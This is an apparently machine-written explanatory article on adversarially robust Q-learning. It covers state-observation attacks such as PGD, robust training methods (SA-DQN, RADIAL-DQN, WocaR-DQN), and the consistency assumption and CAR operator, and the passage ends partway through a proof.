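# Consistency in adversarially robust Q-learning: can one policy be optimal with and without an attack?

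## What does an attack on a Q-learning agent change, and what would a robust agent be?

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, the agent estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. An adversary can make the agent act badly by slightly altering what it observes, such as the pixels of a video game's screen. Researchers in adversarially robust Q-learning want agents that keep earning reward under such attacks. They also want to know whether this robustness lowers the reward an agent earns when there is no attack, or whether a single policy can be optimal in both cases. They usually call the second possibility consistency.

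### Q-learning and the deep Q-network

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) give an example small enough to solve by hand. Its simplest version has three states, here called Start, Good and Bad. From Start, the action "right" leads to Good and "left" leads to Bad, with no reward either way. From Good or Bad, both actions lead back to Start, with a reward of 1 from Good and none from Bad.

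A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected total discounted reward when the agent starts in state s and follows the policy. With γ = 0.9, a policy that always goes right from Start has value 4.74 in Start, 5.26 in Good and 4.26 in Bad. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. In Start, it is 4.74 for going right and 3.84 for going left.

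In an MDP of this kind some policy is best in every state at once. This is the Bellman-optimal policy. Its Q-function, Q\*, obeys the Bellman optimality equation, which ties the value of each action to the values on offer one step later:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in whatever state s′ comes next. Q\* therefore gives the optimal policy, which is to take the action with the highest value in each state.

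Q-learning approaches Q\* without knowing the transition probabilities. After each step, the agent computes the right-hand side of the equation from the reward and next state it just observed, then moves its old estimate part of the way toward the result. For example, if its estimate for "right" in Start is 2 and its best estimate in Good is 4, moving right to Good with a reward of 0 gives 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The difference between 3.6 and the old estimate, 1.6, is the Bellman error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent adds a tenth of this error to its estimate, which becomes 2.16. Enough repetitions bring the estimate to 4.74.

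A table of estimates works for three states, but a video game has far too many states for one. The deep Q-network (DQN), which goes back to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the screen and outputs one Q-value per action. The agent keeps its recent experience in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, because consecutive frames are too similar to learn from efficiently. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write the training objective as the average absolute Bellman error over the states and actions that the agent visits.

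### An attacker between the world and the agent

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard formal model of this kind of attack, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). The attacker ν replaces the true state s with an altered observation ν(s), and the agent chooses its action based on that observation. The next state and the reward still depend on s and the action, not on ν(s). The paper gives the example of a car with a faulty GPS reading. The error does not move the car, but a route that would be safe from the reported position runs into a wall from the real one.

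An attacker who could show the agent anything at all would make the problem trivial, so the model includes a set B(s) of permitted observations for each state. In the experiments this set is a box. The attacker may change every component of the observation at once, each by at most the perturbation radius ε:

$$B_\epsilon(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s}-s\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker's alteration depends only on the current state and follows a rule that doesn't change over time. Most attacks in the literature fit these assumptions, since they work frame by frame against a network that has stopped learning.

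For any fixed policy, there is a strongest adversary, an attacker that lowers the policy's value as far as B(s) allows in every state at once. This is because the attacker faces an ordinary MDP when the policy is fixed. The attacker's actions are the observations it can substitute, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign flipped. Ordinary MDPs have optimal policies, and an optimal policy for this one is the strongest adversary.

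Grand-Clément's three-state example shows how this happens. The attacker can show the agent any state in place of any other. Two policies both go right in Start and in Good, but in Bad, where the choice makes no difference, one goes left and the other goes right. Without an attacker, both are worth 4.74 from Start. The strongest adversary against the policy that goes left in Bad shows it Bad whenever it is in Start. The agent then goes left, lands in Bad, returns to Start, and never earns anything again. The other policy is still worth 4.74 under attack, because it goes right whatever it observes. Ordinary training does not favor either policy, since they are equally good without an attacker.

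This setup gives two measurements. The clean return, often called the natural return in papers, is the reward an agent collects when nobody attacks it. The attacked return is the reward it collects while someone alters its observations, and it means little unless the attack is specified. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using an algorithm other than Q-learning. Its clean return was about 3,168. Random noise lowered the return only to 2,915, but the most damaging of their five attacks lowered it to 734 at the same radius, so a test with only random noise would have made the agent look robust.

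An optimal robust policy π\* is then a policy that is best in every state at once, where each policy faces its own strongest adversary ν\*(π):

$$V^{\pi^*\circ\nu^*(\pi^*)}(s) \;\ge\; V^{\pi\circ\nu^*(\pi)}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every policy } \pi$$

The attacker changes with the policy, so finding an optimal robust policy is much harder than ordinary optimisation. In the toy problem, always going right is such a policy. The attacker can always leave the observation unchanged, so no policy can earn more reward under attack than the best policy earns without one, and always going right earns that much even under attack. Some harder problems have no optimal robust policy.

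"Robust Q-learning" can also mean learning when the agent observes the true state but the transition probabilities are uncertain, because the simulator may differ from the real machine or the machine may wear. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, Wang and Zou let an opponent redirect a fraction R of the transition probability to any states it chooses. Their update gives a weight of 1 − R to the next state's value and R to the value of the worst state in the whole state space, and they prove that it converges to the optimal robust Q-function. Grand-Clément's notes cover the underlying theory of robust MDPs, which are the natural model for a change in a robot's mass or limb length but do not describe an attacker who changes only what the agent observes.

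### Searching for damage and ruling it out

Nobody can compute the strongest adversary exactly for a network that reads a whole game screen. Li and colleagues shrink the Atari screen to 84 × 84 grey pixels, which still leaves the attacker 7,056 numbers to adjust. Researchers instead search for a damaging change and separately compute limits on how much damage any change could do.

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker needs access to the network. For a DQN it notes the action a\* that the network prefers on the true frame, works out for each pixel whether making it lighter or darker would weaken that preference, nudges every pixel a little in the harmful direction, and repeats. If a step leads outside the permitted box, the attacker moves back to the nearest point inside, which is the "projection". In symbols, with step size η, a loss L that grows as the network's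 preference for a\* weakens, and Π for the projection:

$$s^{k+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(s)}\left(s^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{s^k} L(s^k, a^*)\right)$$

Zhang and colleagues ran ten such steps per frame against a DQN that had learned to play Pong, a two-paddle table tennis game. Scores in Pong range from −21 (every point lost) to 21 (every point won). Without an attack, the agent scored 21 in each of 50 episodes. Under PGD with a radius of 1/255, it scored −21 in every episode. That radius let the attacker change each pixel's brightness by at most one step on a 256-step scale. The attack altered only the image the agent received, not the positions of the ball and paddles in the game. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, the same attack reduced a DQN's score from 34.0 to 0.0.

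A failed PGD attack is much weaker evidence of robustness than a successful one is of vulnerability. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for PGD as the standard test. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that other attacks using only gradients will not do much better. They did not rule out isolated points with much higher loss. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. A network still read a handwritten 8 correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points, but an exhaustive search found a permitted change that made it answer 2. Against a game-playing agent, PGD can also fall short because it targets the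 choice on the current frame without taking into account which frame a mistake would do the most damage on. The agent's return under the strongest adversary can therefore be lower than its return under PGD, but not higher.

To compute interval bounds, one feeds the network a range for each pixel instead of a single altered frame, then works out, layer by layer, the range in which each unit's output must lie. If a unit computes 2x − 3y and each input is uncertain by 0.1, the output is uncertain by 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Gowal and colleagues estimate that the method takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. The ranges can be far too wide, because the method ignores how units depend on one another. If two units carry the same value, uncertain by 0.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true answer is exactly 0, but the interval method allows anything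 from −0.2 to 0.2.

The limits are still guaranteed, so if the lowest possible Q-value of the chosen action is above the highest possible Q-value of every other action, no attacker within the radius can change the choice on that frame. The share of frames that pass a check of this kind is the action certification rate. When every frame of a game passes, the attacked return equals the clean return for that game. A low rate can mean that the agent is fragile or only that the limits are loose. The DQN that collapsed in Pong had a rate of 0.0, but so did another Pong agent, trained by Zhang and colleagues, that kept its full return of 21.0 under the ten-step attack.

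### Three things called consistency

The Pong result concerns a trained network. It doesn't show whether the best move in the game was different on the altered frames, and it is hard to see how one shade of grey could change it. Li and colleagues build their theory on this distinction between the network's choice and the best move, and they use "consistency" for three claims that need different kinds of support.

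One is the consistency assumption, which is about the game itself. Under this assumption, the optimal action according to Q\*, the true optimal Q-function, is the same for every observation within the radius of a given state. A trained network's mistakes neither confirm nor refute it. The assumption is stronger than necessary for one policy to be optimal with and without an attack. It fails in the three-state example, because both actions are optimal in Bad but only "right" is optimal in Start. The always-right policy is still optimal with and without the attacker.

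If the theorem's proof is correct, the Bellman-optimal policy is also an optimal robust policy wherever the consistency assumption holds. The same policy is then optimal with and without an attack. Where the assumption fails, one has to check case by case.

The last is about measurements. When Li and colleagues trained their own agents on four Atari games, with five random seeds, the curves for clean return and for return under ten-step PGD were nearly identical. They read this as confirmation of the theory, and it is consistent with the theory, but it was observed only for particular networks under a particular attack. An agent that ignored the screen and pressed buttons at random would also have matching returns, and both would be terrible. Matching returns are evidence of optimality only when they are also high, and even then only to the extent that PGD comes close to the strongest adversary.

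## Why did robustness seem to cost reward?

In a one-step game, the agent starts in state L or state R and picks action A or action B. The reward is 1 for A in L or B in R, and 0 otherwise. The attacker can show the agent either state in place of the other. The Bellman-optimal policy plays A on seeing L and B on seeing R, so its return without an attack is 1. The strongest attacker always swaps the two states, so the agent always picks the wrong action and its return is 0. An agent that chooses by coin toss averages 0.5 with or without the attacker, because it ignores the state it is shown.

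An agent can beat the coin in one state at a time. "Always A" gets 1 in L whatever the attacker shows, and "always B" gets 1 in R. An optimal robust policy would have to get 1 in both states, which no policy can do. Let p be the probability that the agent plays A on seeing L, and q the probability that it plays A on seeing R. In L, the attacker shows whichever state makes A less likely, so the agent gets min(p, q). In R, the attacker shows whichever state makes A more likely, so the agent gets 1 − max(p, q). These two values add up to 1 − |p − q|, which is at most 1, whereas an optimal robust policy would need them to add up to 2.

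The same quantities determine the trade-off between clean return and return under attack in this game. If L and R are equally likely, the average clean return is (1 + p − q)/2 and the average return under the strongest adversary is (1 − |p − q|)/2. For any policy that plays A at least as often on seeing L as on seeing R, the two add up to exactly 1, so any gain in clean return is matched by an equal loss under attack. Remembering past observations would not help, because the game ends after one choice.

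### A counterexample that never ends

Zhang and colleagues gave a counterexample that runs for more steps in the paper that introduced the SA-MDP. It has three states in a ring, S1, S2 and S3, and in each the agent can stay or move to the next. The reward is 1 for moving from S1 and for staying in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker can make any state look like any other to the agent.

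Without an attacker, the best plan is to leave S1 and then stay put. It earns 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 from any state. The attacker ruins it by showing S2 when the agent is in S1, so that it stays, and S1 when it is in S2 or S3, so that it moves on. The agent then never earns anything. These are the values of four policies against their strongest adversaries:

| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
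|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman-optimal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Zhang and colleagues drew two theorems from this example. One is that an agent facing an attacker may need to randomise. In an ordinary MDP, for every randomising policy there is a deterministic policy, one that always picks the same action for the same observation, that does at least as well in every state. That is not true here. Of the eight deterministic policies, six react to what they observe, and the attacker can hold each of those to zero in every state. The other two are "always stay" and "always move on", and each does worse than the coin toss in at least one of the three states.

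The other theorem is that an optimal robust policy need not exist. "Always stay" is worth 100 from S2 and S3, so an optimal robust policy would have to be worth 100 there too. That requires staying in those states with certainty whatever the attacker shows, including S1. But an agent that always stays when it sees S1 can be kept in S1, where it earns nothing, while the coin toss is worth 50 there. The proof covers policies that apply a fixed rule to the current observation. The paper leaves policies that use the history of observations, and other definitions of optimality, to later work.

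The theorem holds for some SA-MDPs, and the attacker in its example can pass off any state as any other. It does not show that an attacker who shifts each pixel of a Pong screen by one brightness step creates the same dilemma. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) also notes that the earlier paper had no explicit algorithm for solving an SA-MDP. Still, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, trace the habit of balancing robustness against clean performance to the conflict the theorem suggested.

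Early experiments also made robustness seem to require giving up reward. The obvious defence is to attack the agent while it trains. When Zhang and colleagues did this on half of a DQN's training frames, its clean score in Pong fell from 21.0 to 10.1, and ten-step PGD still held it to −21.0. In Freeway, the clean score fell from 34.0 to 25.4, and the score under attack was 0.0. This was hardly a trade-off, since the agents lost clean return without gaining robustness.

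### From a bound to a penalty: SA-DQN

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the strongest adversary can take away. It uses the total variation distance, which compares two sets of action probabilities. The distance is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. For any policy π,

$$\max_{s}\left\{V^{\pi}(s)-V^{\pi\circ\nu^*(\pi)}(s)\right\}\;\le\;\alpha\,\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

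$$\alpha = 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|$$

where max |R| is the largest reward in absolute size. If permitted changes to the observation barely change the agent's behaviour, the attacker can do little harm.

The bound limits the gap between clean and attacked value, but not the level of either. It is zero for a policy that picks actions uniformly at random and for one that always takes the same action. It is also very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, although no policy could lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.005. It was used mainly to guide training toward policies that change less within the radius.

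For Q-learning that advice needs some adapting. A DQN takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the distance is 0 if the top action stays the same and 1 if it changes. Such a jump gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a smoother penalty, and the resulting method is SA-DQN:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_{s}\max\left\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\,\max_{a\ne a^*(s)}\big[Q_\theta(\hat s,a)-Q_\theta(\hat s,a^*(s))\big],\;-c\right\}$$

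Here θ stands for the network's weights, a\*(s) is the action with the highest value on the true frame, and c is a positive constant. Suppose that action is "up", but on the most damaging altered frame the network gives "down" a value of 5.2 and "up" a value of 4.7. The penalty is then 0.5, and training raises the value of "up" relative to "down". Once "up" leads by at least c on every permitted frame, the penalty is constant and no longer affects training. Training minimises the ordinary Bellman loss plus κ times this penalty, where κ sets the penalty's weight. One can search for the most damaging frame with PGD or use guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs.

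The required lead can distort the Q-values. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, point out that SA-DQN sets this lead, c, to 1, while two actions may differ in value by much less. The network can then reach that lead only by raising the better action's value, lowering the other's, or both. They found that, in an episode of Freeway, SA-DQN consistently overestimated the discounted reward the agent went on to collect.

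A worse problem arises when the network prefers the wrong action. Suppose the correct values on some frame are 4 for "up" and 5 for "down", but the network currently estimates 4.5 and 4.2. The Bellman loss moves the estimates toward 4 and 5, which would put "down" ahead. The penalty moves them the opposite way, because "up" is ahead by less than the required 1. With squared errors, fixed targets and equal weight on both actions, the estimates move toward 4 + κ/2 and 5 − κ/2 for as long as "up" stays ahead. If κ is below 1, "down" overtakes "up" along the way, and the penalty then favours the correct action. If κ is 1.5, the estimates settle at 4.75 and 4.25, and the agent keeps choosing "up" indefinitely. This happens even at a radius of zero, because the required lead also applies to the true frame.

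Robust training preserves fewer wrong action choices when it starts from a network that already plays well, because an untrained network ranks the wrong action highest in more states.

### RADIAL-DQN and the overlap between actions

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed a method called RADIAL, for "robust adversarial loss", that works from interval bounds. Since no attacker can change a choice whose range of possible Q-values lies wholly above the others, RADIAL-DQN penalises overlap between the ranges:

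$$L_{\text{total}}=(1-\kappa)\,P+\kappa\,L_{\text{DQN}}$$

$$P=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{y}Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\cdot\max\big(0,\;\overline{Q}(s,y,\epsilon)-\underline{Q}(s,a,\epsilon)+c\,Q_{\text{diff}}(s,y)\big)\right]$$

Here L_DQN is the ordinary DQN loss, P is the penalty, a is the action the agent took, and y ranges over the alternative actions. The lines above and below Q mark its upper and lower bounds. Q_diff(s, y) is the amount by which a's Q-value exceeds y's on the true frame, or 0 if it does not, and training treats it as a constant. In the Atari experiments κ was 0.8, so the ordinary loss had four times the weight of the penalty.

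The factor Q_diff at the front keeps the penalty for overlap small when two actions are nearly equal in value, since swapping them would hardly matter. The margin also scales with Q_diff, so the required gap shrinks as the actions get closer in value, which avoids the distortion that a fixed lead of 1 can cause. When the radius is zero, the penalty is zero.

For example, suppose the Q-values are 5 for "up" and 3 for "down", so Q_diff is 2. If the bounds are 4.2 to 5.8 for "up" and 2.3 to 3.7 for "down", the ranges do not overlap and the choice is already safe. But with c = 0.5, the method penalizes any gap smaller than c × Q_diff = 1. The gap here is only 0.5, so the penalty is Q_diff times the shortfall, or 2 × 0.5 = 1. The penalty would be zero with c = 0.25 and 2 with c = 0.75.

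The value of "up" may fall and the value of "down" may rise from their true-frame levels by a combined total of (1 − c) × Q_diff before the penalty begins. In the example, that allowance is 1.5 for c = 0.25, 1.0 for c = 0.5 and 0.5 for c = 0.75. At c = 1 it is zero, so any fall in "up" or rise in "down" within the radius is penalized. Oikarinen and colleagues report that c = 0 did not give the robustness they wanted, and they chose c = 0.5 for simplicity, without tuning it.

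RADIAL-DQN also inherits the problem that the network may prefer the wrong action. The agent takes the action its network prefers, except when it explores at random. Li and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that the method in effect treats the action taken as the correct label, so the penalty can push in the wrong direction if that action is not correct. The push is weaker than SA-DQN's when the estimates are close, because Q_diff is then small, but it has its full strength when the network strongly prefers a wrong action.

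An experiment by Oikarinen and colleagues bears indirectly on this question. Their penalty drops to zero when an exploring agent happens to take the action with the lowest value, and they tried a more symmetric version that would still apply in that case. With this version, clean return in the game RoadRunner fell from 44,495 to 34,905. They suggested that enforcing the margin more strictly might make the policy harder to correct once it had learned wrong Q-values, though this is a conjecture about one result.

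### How much the margin matters

Two teams varied c on RoadRunner and kept the rest of RADIAL-DQN as it was. These are the average scores without an attack and under ten-step PGD at a radius of 5/255, five times the radius used in training:

| Margin c | Clean, Li and colleagues | PGD at 5/255, Li and colleagues | Clean, Oikarinen and colleagues | PGD at 5/255, Oikarinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
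| 0.25 | 14,678 | 13,512 | 20,385 | 11,220 |
| 0.5 | 46,224 | 23,248 | 44,495 | 23,820 |
| 0.75 | 3,992 | 3,992 | 4,870 | 4,870 |

At 0.75, the return was exactly the same with and without an attack, including at smaller radii. Oikarinen and colleagues think that the requirement was too strict and the policy collapsed into a simple behaviour with a low reward. The same thing happened in the game BankHeist, where the agent scored exactly 896 under every condition, compared with a clean return of 1,349.5 at the default margin. These agents resemble the one that always plays A, because attacks can't fool them but they perform poorly.

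The results at 0.25 are harder to explain as a simple trade-off between reward and robustness. A looser constraint should leave the agent freer to pursue clean return, yet clean return fell by more than half in both sets of tests. In BankHeist, the same margin left clean return almost unchanged, at 1,347.5. Li and colleagues warn that a small c may weaken robustness, but their own agent lost only about 8 percent of its already low score at 5/255. Training runs in reinforcement learning vary a good deal, so chance may explain part of this result. The test does show that the method can fail badly both above and below its default setting, which nobody had tuned.

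Changing the training radius produced something closer to a real trade-off. Li and colleagues trained RADIAL-DQN on RoadRunner at 1/255 and again at 5/255. The larger radius lowered its clean return from 46,224 to 35,160 and raised its return under PGD at 5/255 from 23,248 to 34,826. A plausible reason is that a larger radius widens the bounds while the loss function's allowance of (1 − c) × Q_diff stays the same, so the network has to flatten its responses to fit.

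### WocaR-DQN and the worst case

A penalty on changed actions treats every frame as a separate problem. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) objected in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* that an agent's weakness may lie in where it chooses to go. In their example, two routes home are both fine without an attacker, but one passes close to a bomb, where a single wrong step is a disaster. Their method, WocaR ("worst-case-aware robust"), estimates the long-term return under attack and trains the agent to raise it.

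One could estimate that return by training an attacker, but this takes extra play in the environment, which is expensive when the observations are whole screens. Liang and colleagues instead work out which actions an attacker could induce. Let A_adv(s, π) be the set of actions that policy π takes on at least one permitted observation of s. The worst-case value then obeys an equation much like Bellman's, with a minimum over this set in place of the maximum over all actions:

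$$\underline{Q}^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\min_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s',\pi)}\underline{Q}^{\pi}(s',a')\right]$$

Suppose that in the next state the worst-case values are 6 for "up", 4 for "left" and 1 for "down", and that the attacker can induce "up" or "left" but not "down". The training target uses the lowest value among the actions the attacker can induce, which is 4. With no immediate reward and γ = 0.9, the target is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. A separate network learns these values by minimising the squared difference from the target, and it can use old experience from the replay memory. Liang and colleagues proved that applying the equation repeatedly converges to the policy's true value under its strongest adversary, provided the set of inducible actions is exact.

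The full objective adds two terms to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\kappa_{\text{wst}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{wst}}+\kappa_{\text{reg}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

L_wst is the negative of the policy's average worst-case value, so minimising it raises that value. L_reg penalises changes in behaviour within the radius, as SA-DQN does, but weights each state by the difference between its best and worst Q-values. In Pong, a frame gets a high weight when the ball is near the agent's paddle and a low weight when the choice of move matters little. WocaR-DQN, the version for Q-learning, uses one network to learn ordinary Q-values, another to learn worst-case values, and a third to combine the two and pick the actions.

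Such a mixture can favour an action that is not Bellman-optimal. Say the route past the bomb has a clean value of 10 and a worst-case value of 2, and a longer route has values of 8 and 7. If the agent ranks routes by clean value plus κ_wst times worst-case value, it takes the longer one when κ_wst exceeds 0.4. That may be the right choice if the attacker really can make a bomb look like open road. But the worst-case value of 2 is specific to the current network, which may be fooled only because its training is unfinished. If the network could not be misled near the bomb, the short route would be worth 10 even under attack, and an agent that took the longer route would lose 2 points with no benefit.

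The estimate also errs toward pessimism. Nobody can compute the exact set of inducible actions for a large network, so Liang and colleagues use output bounds to find a larger set guaranteed to contain it. The extra actions can lower the minimum but never raise it. Li and colleagues suspect that the estimate is inaccurate in some states and that this contributes to WocaR-DQN's unstable training in the harder games. As safeguards, the design raises the weight on the worst case slowly during training and uses L_reg to shrink the set of inducible actions. If the set shrinks to the agent's own choice in every state, the worst-case value equals the ordinary value and no longer pulls the agent toward detours.

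### A cost of the game or a cost of the loss?

If one policy has both the highest clean value and the highest value under its strongest adversary, it also has the highest weighted sum of the two, whatever the weights. An agent that maximized this sum using the true values would therefore give up no clean reward. SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN instead reward stability around the network's current choice, and WocaR-DQN uses a pessimistic estimate for its current policy. Each can therefore lower clean return even in a game where the two goals do not conflict.

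This makes a fall in clean return weak evidence of a real conflict. Li and colleagues trained a RoadRunner agent at 5/255 with their method, CAR-DQN. It beat the RADIAL-DQN agent trained at the same radius both without an attack (42,545 against 35,160) and under PGD at 5/255 (39,235 against 34,826). So at least part of RADIAL-DQN's loss in clean return was not necessary for robustness in this game. They also saw clean return decline during training for SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN in BankHeist and for RADIAL-DQN in RoadRunner, which they attribute to robustness terms that diverge from the ordinary loss. The curves fit that explanation, but the methods also differed in batch size and in how tight their bounds were, which they also list as possible causes of instability.

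Early evidence suggested that robustness need not cost reward. Zhang and colleagues used a related penalty with an algorithm other than Q-learning and raised a simulated humanoid robot's return without an attack from about 5,271 to 6,624. They remarked that robust training could help even without an adversary. No change of loss function could do the same in the game with states L and R, because the attacker can hide the one fact that determines the right action.

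## What does consistency require, and what follows from it?

Li and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, studied games in which, unlike the one with states L and R, no permitted change to the observation hides anything the right action depends on. To state this condition, they define the intrinsic neighbourhood of a state s, which contains the permitted observations that have the same optimal actions as s:

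$$B^*_\epsilon(s)=\{\hat s\in B_\epsilon(s) : \mathrm{Opt}(\hat s)=\mathrm{Opt}(s)\}$$

Here Opt(s) is the set of actions with the highest Q\* in s, so if two actions tie for best in s, they must also tie for best in ŝ. The consistency assumption is that every state's intrinsic neighbourhood is the whole permitted set, that is, B\*_ε(s) = B_ε(s) for all s.

For example, suppose an agent sits at position 1, 2, 8 or 9 on a line and never moves. Action A is correct at 1 and 2, and action B is correct at 8 and 9. The correct action gives a reward of 1, the wrong one gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Always choosing the correct action gives a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Choosing wrongly once and correctly from then on gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. So at every position, Q\* is 10 for the correct action and 9 for the wrong one.

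With a radius of 1, the attacker can pass off 1 as 2 or 8 as 9, which doesn't change the right action, so the assumption holds. It holds for any radius below 6, the distance from 2 to 8. At a radius of 6, the attacker can show 8 when the agent is at 2. The permitted observations at 2 are then 1, 2 and 8, but the intrinsic neighbourhood is only 1 and 2, so the assumption fails.

The example depends on the empty stretch between 2 and 8. Because the assumption covers every state, if the attacker can show s₁ as s₂ and s₂ as s₃, all three must have the same optimal actions, even if s₁ and s₃ are further apart than the radius. States with different optimal actions must therefore fall into groups more than ε apart. If the agent could be anywhere between 1 and 9, the same action would have to be best everywhere, however small the radius. Taken literally, the assumption is very demanding, although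 it may still hold in nearly all the states of a real task.

### Restricting the attacker instead

In 2025, Li and colleagues replaced the assumption with a new model, the intrinsic state-adversarial Markov decision process (ISA-MDP). This is an SA-MDP whose attacker must choose its observation from the intrinsic neighbourhood B\*(s) instead of the full permitted set B(s). Any game can be turned into an ISA-MDP at any radius, including the line without gaps. Near the point where the best action changes, the attacker can no longer choose observations on the far side.

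The two versions lead to the same theorem by the same proof, but relying on it requires different checks. The consistency assumption is about the environment and can be false. Where it holds, the theorem covers every attacker within the radius. The ISA-MDP assumes nothing about the environment, but its theorem covers only attackers who never show the agent an observation whose optimal action differs from the true state's.

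In the line game at radius 6, the ISA-MDP attacker may not show 8 when the agent is at 2, so the Bellman-optimal agent still earns its 10. An ordinary attacker with the same radius shows 8 at every step, so the agent plays B forever and earns nothing. In the game with L and R, the ISA-MDP attacker has no moves, because each state's intrinsic neighbourhood contains only that state.

A real attacker has no reason to respect this limit, so a guarantee for the ISA-MDP is relevant to real attacks only if the forbidden observations are rare or do little damage. Li and colleagues argue that the difference between the two models is negligible in complex environments, but this requires separate evidence.

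### The consistent adversarial robust operator

To connect Q\* with the values an agent gets under attack, Li and colleagues use an operator, a rule that turns one Q-function into another. The familiar one is the Bellman operator, which puts a Q-function into the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation. Q\* is its fixed point, meaning the function that it leaves unchanged. Their consistent adversarial robust (CAR) operator adds the attacker:

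$$(\mathcal{T}_{car}Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\min_{\hat s'\in B_\epsilon(s')}Q\Big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'}Q(\hat s',a')\Big)\right]$$

The agent takes action a in state s, receives r(s, a) and moves to s′. The attacker then picks an observation ŝ′, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value at ŝ′, which is the inner arg max. The outer Q evaluates that action at s′, the true state, because the reward and the next state depend on it. The minimum represents the attacker's choice of the observation that makes this value lowest. At a radius of zero, the only permitted observation is s′, so the formula becomes the Bellman operator.

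The agent maximises Q at the observation, while the attacker minimises Q at the true state. Li and colleagues point out that this differs from an ordinary minimax problem, where one side maximises and the other minimises the same quantity. The term in brackets is closer to WocaR-DQN's training target, which takes the lowest value among the actions an attacker could induce. But WocaR-DQN's equation evaluates a given policy, whereas in the CAR operator the policy under attack is always the greedy policy of the current Q.

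In the line game, applying the operator to Q\* leaves the values at position 2 unchanged. With a radius of 1, the attacker can show the agent position 1 or 2. The agent picks A either way, and A is worth 10 at position 2. The operator therefore gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 for A and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for B.

With a radius of 6, the attacker shows position 8 and the agent picks B, which is worth only 9 at position 2. The operator now gives 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 for A and 8.1 for B. The drop of 0.9 is the discounted loss from being misled once. A second application gives 8.29 and 7.29, and further applications bring the values down toward 1 and 0, which are the true values at position 2 when the Bellman-optimal policy faces its strongest adversary. The agent gets 1 if it plays A now and nothing after that, because the attacker shows position 8 from then on. At position 1 the values stay at 10 and 9,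 because position 8 is outside the attacker's radius.

### The proof, and a shorter one

If the consistency assumption holds, Q\* is a fixed point of the CAR operator. Whichever observation ŝ′ the attacker picks, the action with the highest Q\* there is also optimal in s′, so its value in s′ is the maximum of Q\*(s′, ·). This value is the same for every permitted observation, so the attacker's minimum equals it too. The CAR operator therefore gives the same result for Q\* as the Bellman optimality operator, which leaves Q\* unchanged.

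Li and colleagues still have to show that Q\* gives the values that the Bellman-optimal policy π actually earns under attack. For a fixed policy and a fixed attacker, those values satisfy a linear equation:

$$Q=r+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}Q$$

ℒ averages Q over the possible next states, using the action that the policy takes on the altered observation. Averaging cannot increase the largest absolute value of a function, and γ is below 1, so the equation has exactly one solution. Q\* solves it for π and the attacker in the operator, so it is the Q-function of π under attack. No stronger attacker exists, because no permitted observation leads π to a worse action.

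It remains to compare π with any other policy π′ that faces its own strongest adversary ν′. Writing ℒ′ for the averaging that goes with π′ and ν′, Li and colleagues derive

$$Q^*-Q^{\pi'\circ\nu'}=\gamma\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\mathcal{L}')^t\,(\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}')Q^*$$

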